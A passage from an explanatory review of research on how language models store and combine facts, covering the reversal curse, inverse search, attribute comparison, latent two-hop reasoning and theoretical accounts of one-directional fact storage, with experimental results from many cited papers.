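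Some easier remedies made little or no difference in most cases. Extra tokens alone didn't noticeably help, whether they came from longer answers or from filler such as "dot dot dot" before the answer. Fine-tuning the model to answer plain questions about the six attributes before teaching it to manipulate them usually helped very little. The one large exception was a small Llama model, whose accuracy at comparing birth months rose from 64.3% to 82.9%.

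### Searching from attributes to names

Inverse search means finding a person from their attributes when the training text always put the name first. For example, Allen-Zhu and Li asked models to name the person born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton who studied Communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. They fine-tuned the models on such questions about half the people and tested the models on the rest.

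This experiment is a more demanding test of the reversal curse than the one with invented celebrities, which included 30 extra facts in both orders to show the model that facts can be reversed. Here the model was trained on inverse search for 50,000 people, but its accuracy on the other 50,000 was still close to zero. This was true even in the easiest version, where the model was given all six attributes and had to give only a first name, one of 400.

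Some of the ten kinds of question have more than one right answer. The 100,000 people share 67,200 possible birth dates, so a date alone matches about 1.5 people on average. A model that could search its memory would still score well above zero on such questions. Questions that list all six attributes leave very little ambiguity.

Allen-Zhu and Li tried 16 versions of the biographies, with one, two or five texts per person, shuffled sentences, and the full name in place of every pronoun. Mixing the questions into pretraining instead of adding them afterwards had raised accuracy on ordinary questions in their earlier work, from 9.7% to over 85% on the single-biography data, but it didn't help with inverse search. Inverse search results were almost the same with larger models and 50 times as many people, each described in a practically unlimited number of wordings.

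Models did find some of the names when they were trained on four more versions of the data, in which one or more attributes come before the person's name. One such biography begins "The person was born on October 2, 1996" and ends by giving the name as Anya Briar Forger. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that this is no longer inverse search, because the question has the same order as the training text. The comparison shows that the models had enough capacity and could understand the questions, but needed the facts in the right order. Later work on reverse training builds on this finding.

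### GPT-4 on birthdays, novels and Bible verses

Allen-Zhu and Li tested GPT-4 in the summer of 2023 to see whether a much larger model has the same weaknesses. They took biographies from Wikipedia and kept 4,779 people whose birth dates GPT-3.5 could give correctly. GPT-4 gave these dates correctly about 99% of the time. They then asked it whether one person was born before another and told it to answer only yes or no.

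For people born between 1900 and 1950, GPT-4 was right 71.1% of the time, against 51.0% for guessing. For people born between 1900 and 1910, it was right 52.3% of the time, slightly below the 54.5% baseline. In examples about politicians, GPT-4 could correct its mistakes when Allen-Zhu and Li let it state the birth dates first.

They suggest that GPT-4 did worse on the earlier decade because it had seen fewer relevant examples in training. This is possible, since Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro could directly recall 84.6% of the facts it had stored from popular Wikipedia pages but only 63.3% of those from unpopular ones. A simpler explanation is that the birth dates were closer together. If birth dates are spread evenly, two people born in the same decade are only three or four years apart on average, compared with about 17 years for two born in the same half-century. A model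 with rough estimates of when people lived could do fairly well on the wider range without comparing any dates, but would be close to guessing on the narrower one.

The tests of inverse search used well-known texts. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. Most people who know a novel or a poem by heart would also struggle to recite it backwards, so this doesn't show a weakness specific to language models. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore added a task in which the model has to supply the first character of a four-character Chinese idiom from the other three, using 2,244 common idioms. They estimate that an average Chinese person with a middle-school education would get over 80% right, though they didn't test anyone. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had great difficulty with the task.

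GPT-4 could, however, find the preceding verse in the Bible. When asked what comes before a verse, it wrote that verse's number, say 9:5, subtracted one to get 9:4, and recited verse 9:4. Each step goes in a direction that appears in the training data, because Bible texts on the internet sometimes print the number before the verse and sometimes after it. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding line numbers to other important documents so that models can search them the same way. The workaround needs ordered labels, though, and there is no obvious equivalent for finding Anya from her employer.

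### How much model size matters

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that these limits hold "regardless of model size", but their controlled experiments cover a narrow range, from a 12-layer version of GPT-2 with roughly 100 million parameters to models about 5.5 times bigger. By comparison, Berglund and colleagues' GPT-3 models differed in size by a factor of 500. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that larger models aren't needed when the data is so clean and the training so long, and they cite GPT-4 as a sign that scale doesn't solve the problem. But they call the GPT-4 tests illustrative, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what it was trained on. In May 2024 they added that GPT-4 and Llama-3 were still getting simple examples wrong, which shows that the errors persisted but not how common they were.

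For inverse search, the claim about size is fairly convincing because the scores are near zero everywhere and agree with the results for GPT-3. The evidence for comparison is weaker, and the paper's own data don't match its statement that ranking 100 majors "barely outperforms random" even with 2.5 million training examples. In the detailed results for the largest Mistral model, accuracy stayed near chance up to 250,000 people but rose to 63.8% at one million and 69.7% at 2.5 million, or 73.0% for the version that had first practised recalling attributes. Accuracy remained near zero only for computing the difference between two scores, at 1.2% and 3.8%.

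At least some of this improvement comes from practice rather than size. With questions about 50,000 people, the large Mistral model picked the luckier major 51.4% of the time, no better than the small GPT-2 model's 53.9%. The Mistral model was better at comparing days of the month (66.7% against 56.7%), but a Llama model the same size as the GPT-2 model scored 64.0%. The large model also had 50 times as many biographies to learn, so these results don't isolate the effect of size.

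In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) later ran broader tests on ten ordinary pretrained models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They asked questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" about ten attributes, including the heights of buildings and the atomic numbers of elements. They also asked each model for the two numbers separately, then checked whether comparing those numbers would have given the right answer.

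All the models would have done substantially better by comparing the numbers they gave for each item than they did by answering directly. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same gap. But direct comparison also improved with size, from barely above chance in the smallest models. Better knowledge doesn't fully explain the improvement, since Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but compared items less well.

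Lehmann and colleagues then looked at what the models relied on instead. The order in which the question mentioned the two items had the strongest influence. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured. Models also tended to choose the more famous item and the one whose name is more closely associated with words like "longest". For the smallest models, a simple statistical formula based on these three cues predicted the answers better than the models' own numbers did. The 32-billion-parameter models' answers matched their numbers more often, especially when the numbers were far apart or accurate.

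Letting the Qwen3 models think first raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, much less than hints did for majors in the biographies. Lehmann and colleagues read a sample of the reasoning and found that models often chose an answer and then produced numbers to justify it. Allen-Zhu and Li had trained their models to write only the relevant facts before answering, so a chain of thought seems to help most when it retrieves the facts first.

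There is also evidence that models compare stored values internally. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 8B which of two people was born first, using only people whose birth years it could give. Accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 75.6% across ten prompts. With the best prompt, they looked for a direction in the model's activations that tracks birth year. Shifting the second person's activations along this direction changed the model's answer much more often than a random shift did. So the model was using something like a stored year to make the comparison, although it wrote out no intermediate steps and was often wrong.

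The clearest counterexample is a small model, an eight-layer transformer that Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained from scratch in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. Its training data gave 20 attributes for each of 1,000 invented entities, with 20 possible values per attribute. The data also included many comparisons, such as which of two entities is older, but none involving a randomly chosen 10% of the facts. The model was then tested on comparisons that used those facts, which it had seen only as plain statements.

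Wang and colleagues' model learned to compare two stored values without writing any steps, but only after they kept training it long after it had memorised the training data, a delayed generalisation called grokking. They found that the network's lower layers retrieved both values in parallel and the upper layers compared them. The link between the retrieved values and the answer had grown much stronger during the extra training. This supports the idea that a model needs a mechanism for processing a fact after retrieving it, and that ordinary training may stop before that mechanism has formed.

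Wang and colleagues' result doesn't directly contradict the biography experiments, because their model had only 20 values to compare rather than 100 and saw the comparisons throughout training rather than in later fine-tuning. They also found that the proportion of derived facts in the data mattered more than the amount of data. Still, their result shows that a small transformer can learn to compare stored facts without writing them out first. The biography results are better evidence that normal training rarely produces this skill than that there is a fixed limit.

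Changing the architecture may help too. A looped model runs text through the same layers several times, which gives it more steps of computation without more parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) found that looping four times didn't increase how much a model could store but did improve its accuracy on a synthetic test of knowledge manipulation, compared with ordinary models of the same size. One would expect this if models retrieve facts too late in the stack, since a second pass lets the lower layers work on them.

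The newest models can do much more without writing out intermediate steps. In September 2026, Subramani asked GPT-6 Astra to take the inventor that Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. It was right in all 20 attempts with no reasoning tokens, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 30%. Answering requires recalling several separate facts and performing an operation on a recalled name, counting its letters. Subramani suspects that Astra's looped design is part of the reason for its success. This was an informal test with 24 prompts about well-known facts, and it provides little evidence about inverse search. But the result is hard to reconcile with the view that models must write a stored fact down before they can perform even one operation on it.

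## Combining two separately learned facts

"Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" is a two-hop question because answering it requires two facts that share an entity. Researchers call this shared entity, here John Lennon, the bridge entity, and the question doesn't name him. A model that answers without a chain of thought has to identify Lennon internally and use that to recall his spouse, Yoko Ono. A prompt that names only the company behind the Pangolin assistant poses a similar problem.

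How well models combine two separately learned facts depends heavily on where the facts came from. Models up to GPT-4o have failed completely with two invented facts that they learned from separate texts in fine-tuning. GPT-4 seldom succeeded with two real facts that it learned in pretraining, but some newer models often do.

### Shortcuts to a right answer

A correct answer about Lennon is weak evidence that a model combined two facts, because many web pages mention both "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, and the model could have learned to connect them directly. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may often have seen her name near "United States", or it may guess the United States because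 that is a common answer. Their dataset, SOCRATES, leaves out questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training, and questions that a model could guess.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, took similar precautions when they tested 19 models on questions about the real world. They dropped questions that a model could answer with part of the question missing, and counted only those for which the model knew both facts. The models did better with a chain of thought. Without one, many scored zero on most types of question, although the gap between the two conditions may be narrowing as models get larger. The models might still have memorised some answers, so the researchers turned to invented facts.

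### Invented couples and their birthplaces

Their main experiment uses 693 triplets, each containing a person, their spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. The names are odd because the researchers wanted each to be a single token.

For 450 of the triplets, the training data contains both facts and the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" Some answers include the intermediate step, and others give only the city. These examples should teach a model how to join two facts. For the other 243 triplets, the training data contains only the two separate facts, and the test asks the two-hop question about them. With 30 wordings of each item, the training data has 68,580 question-and-answer pairs.

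Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the individual facts and answered new two-hop questions well with a chain of thought, though GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini. Without a chain of thought, all four scored at chance.

For Llama and Qwen, the researchers also measured the loss on the correct city. Throughout training, it was about the same as the loss on cities shuffled among the questions, so neither model had made even the partial progress that may not show up in an accuracy score.

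The loss function gives some reason to expect this. The separate facts contribute the terms

−log P(Hay | Russ is married to) and −log P(Showing | Hay was born in)

and neither makes Showing more likely after a question that mentions only Russ. The same is true of the reversal curse, where no term covers the reverse query. But here the training data did include direct two-hop answers for 450 other triplets. The models learned those answers without learning a method that worked on new ones.

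### Trying to force the connection

A model can use a recalled spouse only in later layers, as with the recalled birth months in the biography experiments. Suppose it stores Hay's birthplace, Showing, in layer 10 and Russ's marriage to Hay in layer 20. It then retrieves Hay's name only after passing the layer that could have supplied the birthplace.

Balesni and colleagues point out that this can't be the whole explanation. If models stored facts in random layers, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy should be around 50% rather than at chance. They also tested the idea on Llama 3 8B by training only the lower layers on the marriages and only the higher layers on the birthplaces. The loss on two-hop questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

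Next they added a second loss, which pushed the model to represent the bridge entity in layer 10 when it read a phrase such as "Russ's spouse". One version trained the internal state to predict the token "Hay", and the other trained it to resemble the vector that the model uses for "Hay" as an input word. Neither version helped, but the model learned to represent the bridge only for the triplets in its training questions, not for the test ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether representing the right bridge would help a model answer a new question.

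### Facts that appear together

Llama 3 8B did begin to answer without written steps when each training document contained both facts about a triplet. Balesni and colleagues always put the marriage before the birthplace, so that the reversal curse wouldn't interfere. They suggest that because "Russ" now comes before the city "Showing" in the same text, the model can learn to predict the city directly from Russ. If so, the model is recalling an association it learned in training, not combining two facts when it answers.

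Irrelevant text between the two facts mattered only if it introduced other couples. Sentences about Russ's height and love of climbing made little difference. Facts about three other triplets lowered accuracy, and facts about ten reduced it to chance, though the loss remained better than chance. Real web pages often have other material between related facts, so this kind of learning may be inconsistent during pretraining.

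Without fine-tuning, the same model also scored above zero when the prompt contained both facts along with the facts for ten other triplets, which meant it didn't need to retrieve anything from its weights.

This ability isn't automatic, though. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026), a later paper in the same series as the biography experiments, tested models with up to eight billion parameters, pretrained on up to a trillion tokens of ordinary text. Each prompt contained three people's birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question about a birth year that required combining two of these facts. None of the models reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. The largest did slightly better, but most of its advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. Latent two-hop reasoning seems to appear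 late in training even when the prompt contains all the facts.

### One invented fact and one real one

Fine-tuned facts might be stored differently from those learned in pretraining. To check, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B only the first fact and relied on its existing knowledge for the second. For example, they trained it to state that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked it who created her favourite language. They used 17 sets of about 20 facts each.

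The model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out intermediate steps. Since each answer depends on the real fact, accuracy could reach only about 65%, so the model combined the facts in roughly a third of the cases where it could have. Accuracy varied a lot with the type of entity. Memorised answers can't explain the result, because nobody had written about Nadia's favourite language.

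This experiment changed the paper's conclusion. The abstract of the first version, by Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), reported that models fail completely unless the two facts appear together in training or in the prompt. The revised abstract describes models as "undeniably capable" of latent two-hop reasoning. That description is justified, but 20% is still a low score for such a simple inference. The researchers found no explanation in the learning rate, the number of passes through the data or the use of paraphrases. They didn't test the opposite arrangement, in which the first fact is real and the second invented.

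### A word to write or an entity to look up

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from the bridge entity's two roles, as the output of the first fact and the input to the second. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce an internal state that makes "Hay" the likely next token. When it learns where Hay was born, "Hay" is part of the input text and enters at the first layer of the network. A two-hop question requires the model to use the output of the first step as the input to the second, but nothing in training makes these two representations alike. A chain of thought avoids this problem because the model writes "Hay", which then becomes part of its input text.

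They offer this as speculation, and it doesn't obviously explain why the model sometimes succeeded with Scala, which it also learned as an output for Nadia.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested the idea by changing a model's existing knowledge. For example, after fine-tuning teaches a model that a person is now a citizen of Japan, it can state the new citizenship. But when asked for the head of state of that person's country, it often names the leader of the person's old country or answers "Japan".

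Shi first used patching to find the layers in which a model reads the bridge entity. Patching replaces the model's internal state at one point with a state from another run, in this case the original model's state as it read "Japan" in the neutral sentence "This is about Japan." In an unedited Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, patching helped the model answer in roughly layers 2 to 10 but not in late layers. Fine-tuning made the model output "Japan" without making it treat the person's country as Japan. The state at the bridge was no closer to the original model's representation of the new country than it had been before fine-tuning.

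Patching the right state into the fine-tuned models largely repaired the second step. On 213 sentence-completion questions, models trained with several existing methods scored 21% to 28% without the patch and 54% or 55% with it, slightly above the 51% that the original Qwen2.5-7B scored with its own facts. Patching in the state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. This is good evidence that the models could still carry out the second step and lacked only a usable bridge.

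A patch needs someone to supply the right answer to the first step, so Shi also built the correction into training. The method, LEGIBLE, adds this term to the usual loss:

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the model's internal state after a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name, and e is the original model's state after reading "Japan" in the neutral sentence. Training lowers the term by making the two states alike. Another term keeps the states for other people from changing. LEGIBLE does not train on two-hop questions.

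With this loss, accuracy on the 213 questions rose from 30% to 71% on Qwen2.5-7B. The original model scored 54% on the same chains with its own facts. These figures count a question as correct if the model gets either of two wordings right. Under a stricter score, which rejects answers that also name the bridge or the old answer, LEGIBLE scored 50% and the original model 35%. When Shi instead pulled the bridge towards the representation that makes a model *write* the country's name, keeping everything else the same, accuracy was only 22% or 23%.

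LEGIBLE also improved results on Balesni and colleagues' test, which used invented people whose favourite things and workplaces were real. Llama 3 8B's score rose from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the question named the real entity. Using a larger model helped much less than changing the training. On Shi's 213 questions, ordinary fine-tuning scored 30% with seven billion parameters and 38% with 14 billion, while LEGIBLE scored 78% with 14 billion.

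Teaching Qwen2.5-7B one new fact with LEGIBLE did a lot of damage to its related knowledge. After training, it answered only 66% of the questions it had previously got right about the same relation for other people, though this was better than the 42% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Shi's results also help explain the 20% score with Scala. Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes happens to move the bridge towards the right entity. When it did so in most of the relevant layers, models answered 36% to 45% of the questions correctly, compared with 14% to 24% otherwise. However, all of Shi's bridges are real entities that the model already knows. Hay is not such an entity, so the model has no representation of it to copy, and this method does not solve the experiment with two invented facts.

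### Practice at combining facts

In two papers from the summer of 2026, researchers trained models from scratch, which let them control whether the training data ever combined a fact with another. For *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) extended the synthetic biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li by giving each of 100,000 invented people a friend and an enemy. They then asked the models questions such as when a person's closest friend was born.

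The researchers divided the people into two groups. Everyone had ordinary biographies, but only the first group also appeared in pretraining texts that combined two facts. Friends and enemies always came from the same group. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the model on questions about 75% of the first group and tested it on the rest of that group and on the second group.

A small GPT-2 model pretrained without any combined texts correctly answered at least 93% of one-fact questions but almost no two-fact questions. Karmim and colleagues then tried nine ways of adding to the pretraining data. Some of the added texts stated a combined fact without naming the friend, some also named the friend, and some used a structured format instead of ordinary sentences. The best mixture raised two-fact accuracy to 76% for the first group, but accuracy for the second group stayed at 1% or 2% under all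 nine.

In some conditions the model could also no longer recall many of the second group's individual facts, which explains part of this failure. But in one condition it recalled 97% of them and still answered only 1% of the two-fact questions correctly. The result for the second group was also flat from 124 million to 774 million parameters, a narrow range compared with the GPT-3 tests of the reversal curse.

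Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must see a person in combined contexts during pretraining before it can combine facts about them. But the model may have reached 76% without learning to combine facts. The texts that helped gave combined facts without the friend's name, so the model may have stored many of these facts whole. The researchers also suspect that it learned associations specific to each person rather than a reusable method. Accuracy on questions that needed three facts stayed at about 1% even for the first group, which fits this explanation.

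One of their results is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment on invented couples. Pretraining texts that named both the friend and the friend's attribute didn't help unless the data also included texts that left the friend out. In the earlier experiment, though, Llama 3 8B improved when both facts about a triplet appeared in the same document. The results may differ because Llama is a much larger model and had ordinary pretraining.

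Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, separated the two facts more carefully. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities, written as strings of symbols. The training data also included 273,600 two-hop combinations drawn from 95% of the facts, while the other 5% appeared only on their own. The researchers could then test either kind of fact as the first or second hop.

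In the table, "practised" means that the training data included combinations of facts of this kind, and "isolated" means that it included such facts only on their own. None of the test combinations appeared in training.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Improved later in training | 97% |
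| Practised | Isolated | Near chance | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% |

For the standard model, practice mattered mainly for the second fact. Zhang and colleagues traced this to how the model's layers divide the work. The lower layers found the bridge entity correctly, and the upper layers should then have looked up the second fact. But when the model learns an isolated fact, its lower layers already find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into an output token, so the upper layers never learned to look up that fact. Training the upper layers on the isolated facts, in the form of internal states instead of words, greatly improved the scores that had been near chance.

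The looped model runs the same four layers twice, so it can look up an isolated fact on the second pass. It also did well on natural-language data derived from Wikidata, where a GPT-style version scored 79% when only the second fact was isolated and 66% when both facts were.

The two papers agree where their tests overlap. Both facts are isolated in Karmim and colleagues' second group, and Zhang and colleagues' standard model also fails in that case. Karmim and colleagues couldn't test a new person with a familiar friend, because friends always came from the same group. Zhang and colleagues' second row covers that case, and the model improved there. Nadia and Scala are a similar case, provided pretraining had given Llama practice at using facts about Scala as a second step. So the claim that exposure in pretraining is necessary seems too strong for the first fact. For the second, the looped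 model suggests that whether it's necessary depends on the architecture.

Shi attributes the failure to the bridge, while Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the layers that use the bridge. Both accounts can be right, because Shi's second facts are real ones that the model can already combine with other facts. Both problems may affect the invented couples.

Another fix is to teach the model that the bridge entity is the same whether it appears as an output or an input. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, did this by adding training examples in which the bridge entity is both the input and the answer. If the facts are a → b and b → c, the extra example is b → b. In the simplest case, transformers of several designs then answered nearly all unseen two-hop questions without any two-hop examples in training. Accuracy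 fell steadily as the number of relations increased from one to nine.

Their analysis suggests that the simplest model isn't working in two steps at all. It is a one-layer network that gives each possible answer a score by adding up contributions from the tokens in the question:

score(c) = W(a, c) + W(r₁, c) + W(r₂, c)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two relations, and W is a table of learned numbers. The relations determine only what type of answer is likely, so the model can pick the right c only if a raises c's score. Training on b → b and b → c makes b raise the scores of both b and c. Training on a → b makes a resemble b, and because this kind of training favours solutions with shared structure, a also raises c's score. Standard GPT-2 models showed a similar pattern.

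Lin and colleagues also report that when fine-tuned mainstream models answered two-hop questions correctly, they had formed a direct association between the first entity and the answer. A correct answer may therefore show that a model has combined two facts, but not that it did so in two steps when asked.

### Newer models on real facts

A test from January 2026 shows how far models have improved on facts they learned in pretraining. It uses pairs that nobody is likely to have written about together. For example, one question asks for the element whose atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Models had to answer immediately, with these results:

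| Model | Questions needing two facts | Questions needing three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models tested were at or near chance on questions that needed four facts. The later Claude Opus 4.5 knew 99.7% of the individual facts and answered 96.8% of the questions when it could reason in writing, so missing knowledge doesn't explain its failures. Without written reasoning, it did worse than the older Opus 4.

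The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from tests with filler tokens. After the question, the prompt continued with the numbers from 1 to 300, which gave the model more positions at which to compute but no new information. Without filler, Gemini scored 46% on two-fact questions and 18% on three-fact ones, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. Filler had made no noticeable difference to the small models trained on biographies, so the ability to use it may be among the things that have improved.

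Gemini's figures are somewhat uncertain because users can't turn its reasoning off. The test used prompts that discouraged reasoning, limited answers to 20 tokens and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong, but the model might still have reasoned without the service reporting it. The test's author puts the chance that this seriously inflated the scores at slightly under 10%. Gemini's poor performance on four-fact questions is evidence against such inflation, because hidden written steps would have made those questions easy.

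These scores are low compared with Shi's, where seven- and eight-billion-parameter models combined their own facts about half the time, but the difference isn't evidence of a trend. Shi's questions were easier, since a web page about a politician may well also name the country's head of state, which gives a model a shortcut to the answer. Shi's scoring was also more lenient.

GPT-6 Astra has since combined longer chains of facts. Subramani tried longer versions of the question about Belgrade's airport that describe Belgrade instead of naming it. Astra was right 70% of the time when the question called Belgrade the capital furthest down the Danube, 62% when it also described the Danube as the longest river flowing through Ulm, and 20% when it also described Ulm as the birthplace of Albert Einstein. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 0% and 4% on these versions. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage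 chains of about four or five facts, and Sol two or three. Subramani made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers. The service reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 samples from each model.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from Astra's looped design. Raschka notes in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* that reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token, as would adding ordinary layers or using a larger model. But Subramani observes that Astra's computation for each token is apparently no more than twice as deep as GPT-4's. If that's right, depth alone seems unlikely to explain such a large improvement. Zhang and colleagues' results with small models suggest that looping has a more specific benefit, letting a model use a fact in the second step even if that fact only appeared on its own in training.

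In all these tests on newer models, the bridge is familiar, such as a number, a famous person or a capital city. The number 86 appears in many contexts in a model's training data, both as an answer and as part of a question, whereas Hay appeared in only two facts in the fine-tuning data. Nobody seems to have published a test of Gemini 3 Pro or Astra on two invented facts learned from separate documents, so it's unknown whether they would do better than GPT-4o did with Russ and Hay.

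## Explanations of the one-way storage of facts

A very small model shows how training can store a fact in only one direction. Its vocabulary has four tokens, A, B, C and D, and the model is a table of scores with a row for each current token and a column for each possible next token. To turn a row into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. All 16 scores start at zero, so each token has a 0.25 probability of coming next, whatever the current token is.

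Now train this model on "A then B" for one step of gradient descent. The loss is −log P(B | A), or about 1.39. For each score in row A, the gradient of the loss is the token's current probability, minus 1 if the token is B. That makes −0.75 for B and 0.25 for each of the others. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times the step size, here 1, which leaves these scores:

| Current token | Next: A | Next: B | Next: C | Next: D |
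|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of B after A has almost doubled:

P(B | A) = e^0.75 / (e^0.75 + 3e^−0.25) ≈ 2.12 / 4.45 ≈ 0.48

The prediction did not use row B, so that row's gradient is zero and P(A | B) is still 0.25. A second step on the same text raises P(B | A) to about 0.65, and further steps bring it closer to 1, but none of these steps changes row B.

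Real models compute their scores from vectors and weights that every prompt shares, rather than from a separate entry for each pair of tokens, so training on one sentence changes the predictions for many others. An explanation has to show why this sharing doesn't carry the fact into row B.

### What shared weights could add

Suppose a model represents each token x by a vector φ(x) and scores y as the next token after x by the dot product φ(x)·φ(y). This product is the same in either order, so training on "A then B" would raise the score of A after B by exactly as much as the score of B after A, and the reversal curse would not arise.

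A model that treated both word orders alike would be bad at language, because it would expect "San" after "Francisco" as strongly as "Francisco" after "San". Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) make a similar point in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*. If the loss were changed to treat both orders alike, a model trained on "John is tall" might learn to write "tall is John".

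Language models can avoid this because they have weights between the two vectors. In the simplest version, the score is φ(x)ᵀWφ(y), where W is a matrix that training adjusts. The part of a training step that favours B after A adds cφ(A)φ(B)ᵀ to W, where c is a positive number. If the vectors have length 1, this raises the forward score by c and the reverse score by c(φ(A)·φ(B))². For random vectors with 768 dimensions, the width of a small GPT-2, (φ(A)·φ(B))² averages 1/768, or about 0.0013, so the reverse score barely rises, much as in the four-token table.

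The vectors don't have to stay random, though. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to memorise the links in a large tree with many long paths leading out from one root. They also trained the models to write the full path to some of the endpoints. The models could then write the path to endpoints left out of this training, without first working through the links in text. The researchers found that the models' vectors reflected the shape of the whole tree, including relationships between points that never appeared together in training.

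Even so, Noroozizadeh and colleagues found it important to train on each link in both directions to avoid the reversal curse, though this may be unnecessary for smaller trees. They also can't fully explain why a transformer arranges its vectors this way when a plain lookup table would fit the training data equally well. A model can evidently store more than the pairs it has seen, but the extra information doesn't reliably include their reversals.

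Ma and colleagues show mathematically how a small change in the data can determine whether a model stores facts in only one direction. Their one-layer transformer gets its scores from the product of two weight matrices. Among the tables of scores that fit the data, gradient descent on this product favours those with a small nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), which tends to be low when the rows follow a common pattern.

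A table for just A and B gives the idea. Suppose training requires a score of 1 for B after A, and call the reverse score c. If the other entries are zero, the norm is 1 + c for any c of zero or more, so the cheapest choice is c = 0. Now add the statements "A is A" and "B is B", which require a score of 1 for each token after itself. For c between 0 and 1, the norm becomes

√(5 − 2c + c²)

This is about 2.24 at c = 0 and exactly 2 at c = 1, so filling in the reverse entry now gives a smaller value than leaving it empty. The added statements contain no information about how A and B are related, but they give the two rows a common pattern that the reverse fact completes.

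The full proof covers many pairs and compares the scores of right and wrong answers. After training on forward facts alone, the model gives the right name exactly the same score as every other candidate. When training also includes the identity statements, the model gives the right name the highest score. The proof assumes that the vector for the inverse relation ("wife") is exactly the negative of that for the original relation ("husband"), so the model starts with the relations as opposites and has to learn only the facts.

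### Asymmetric weights

Zhu, Huang and colleagues prove that the reverse direction stays near its starting point in two simple models. One is the model with a matrix W between fixed random vectors. Its training data contains many pairs in both orders, such as authors and their books, and one pair in a single order. Let L be the training loss and L_rev the loss on the missing reverse. For any ε between 0 and 1, if the vectors have enough dimensions, then with high probability

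L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

throughout training. With ε = 0.01, for instance, the training loss can fall to a thousandth of its initial value while the reverse loss stays above 93% of its own.

Their main theorem concerns a one-layer transformer that learns three-token sentences of the form "A → B" and "B ← A", where the arrows are tokens for a relation and its inverse. If a fact appears in only one order, say "A → B", the probability of B after "A →" approaches 1 as training continues, but the probability of A after "B ←" never exceeds 1/M, where M is the vocabulary size. Jeon and colleagues' result for the sequence AB, described in the first section, is a version of this theorem.

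The proof assumes that the relevant weights start at zero, that each entity and relation is a single token, and that the last token in the prompt doesn't attend to itself. Under these assumptions, the prediction depends on one row of a table, the one for the first entity in the sentence. If an entity only ever comes last, training never updates its row, as with row B in the four-token model.

Under these assumptions, only the first entity affects the prediction, so the model gives the same answer after "B ←" as after "B →", regardless of the relation. The training data includes other pairs in both orders to show that the two relations are inverses, but this model can't represent that rule. The theorem therefore proves that one sentence doesn't teach its own reverse, but not that a model able to learn the rule would fail to apply it.

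The experiments are better evidence on that point. The researchers trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style transformer on 140 pairs of entities in both orders and 60 pairs in only one. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but on the missing reverses it did no better than guessing uniformly from its 800-token vocabulary. Its scores for the second entity given the first were high in every order it had seen and close to zero in the orders it hadn't. But 140 examples may be too few to learn a general rule from.

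Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested whether a model can learn the rule and still fail. They trained small models from scratch on invented families. For some families, the training text included both "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A"; for others, it included only the first. They then asked the models about the incomplete families, with questions starting from either person.

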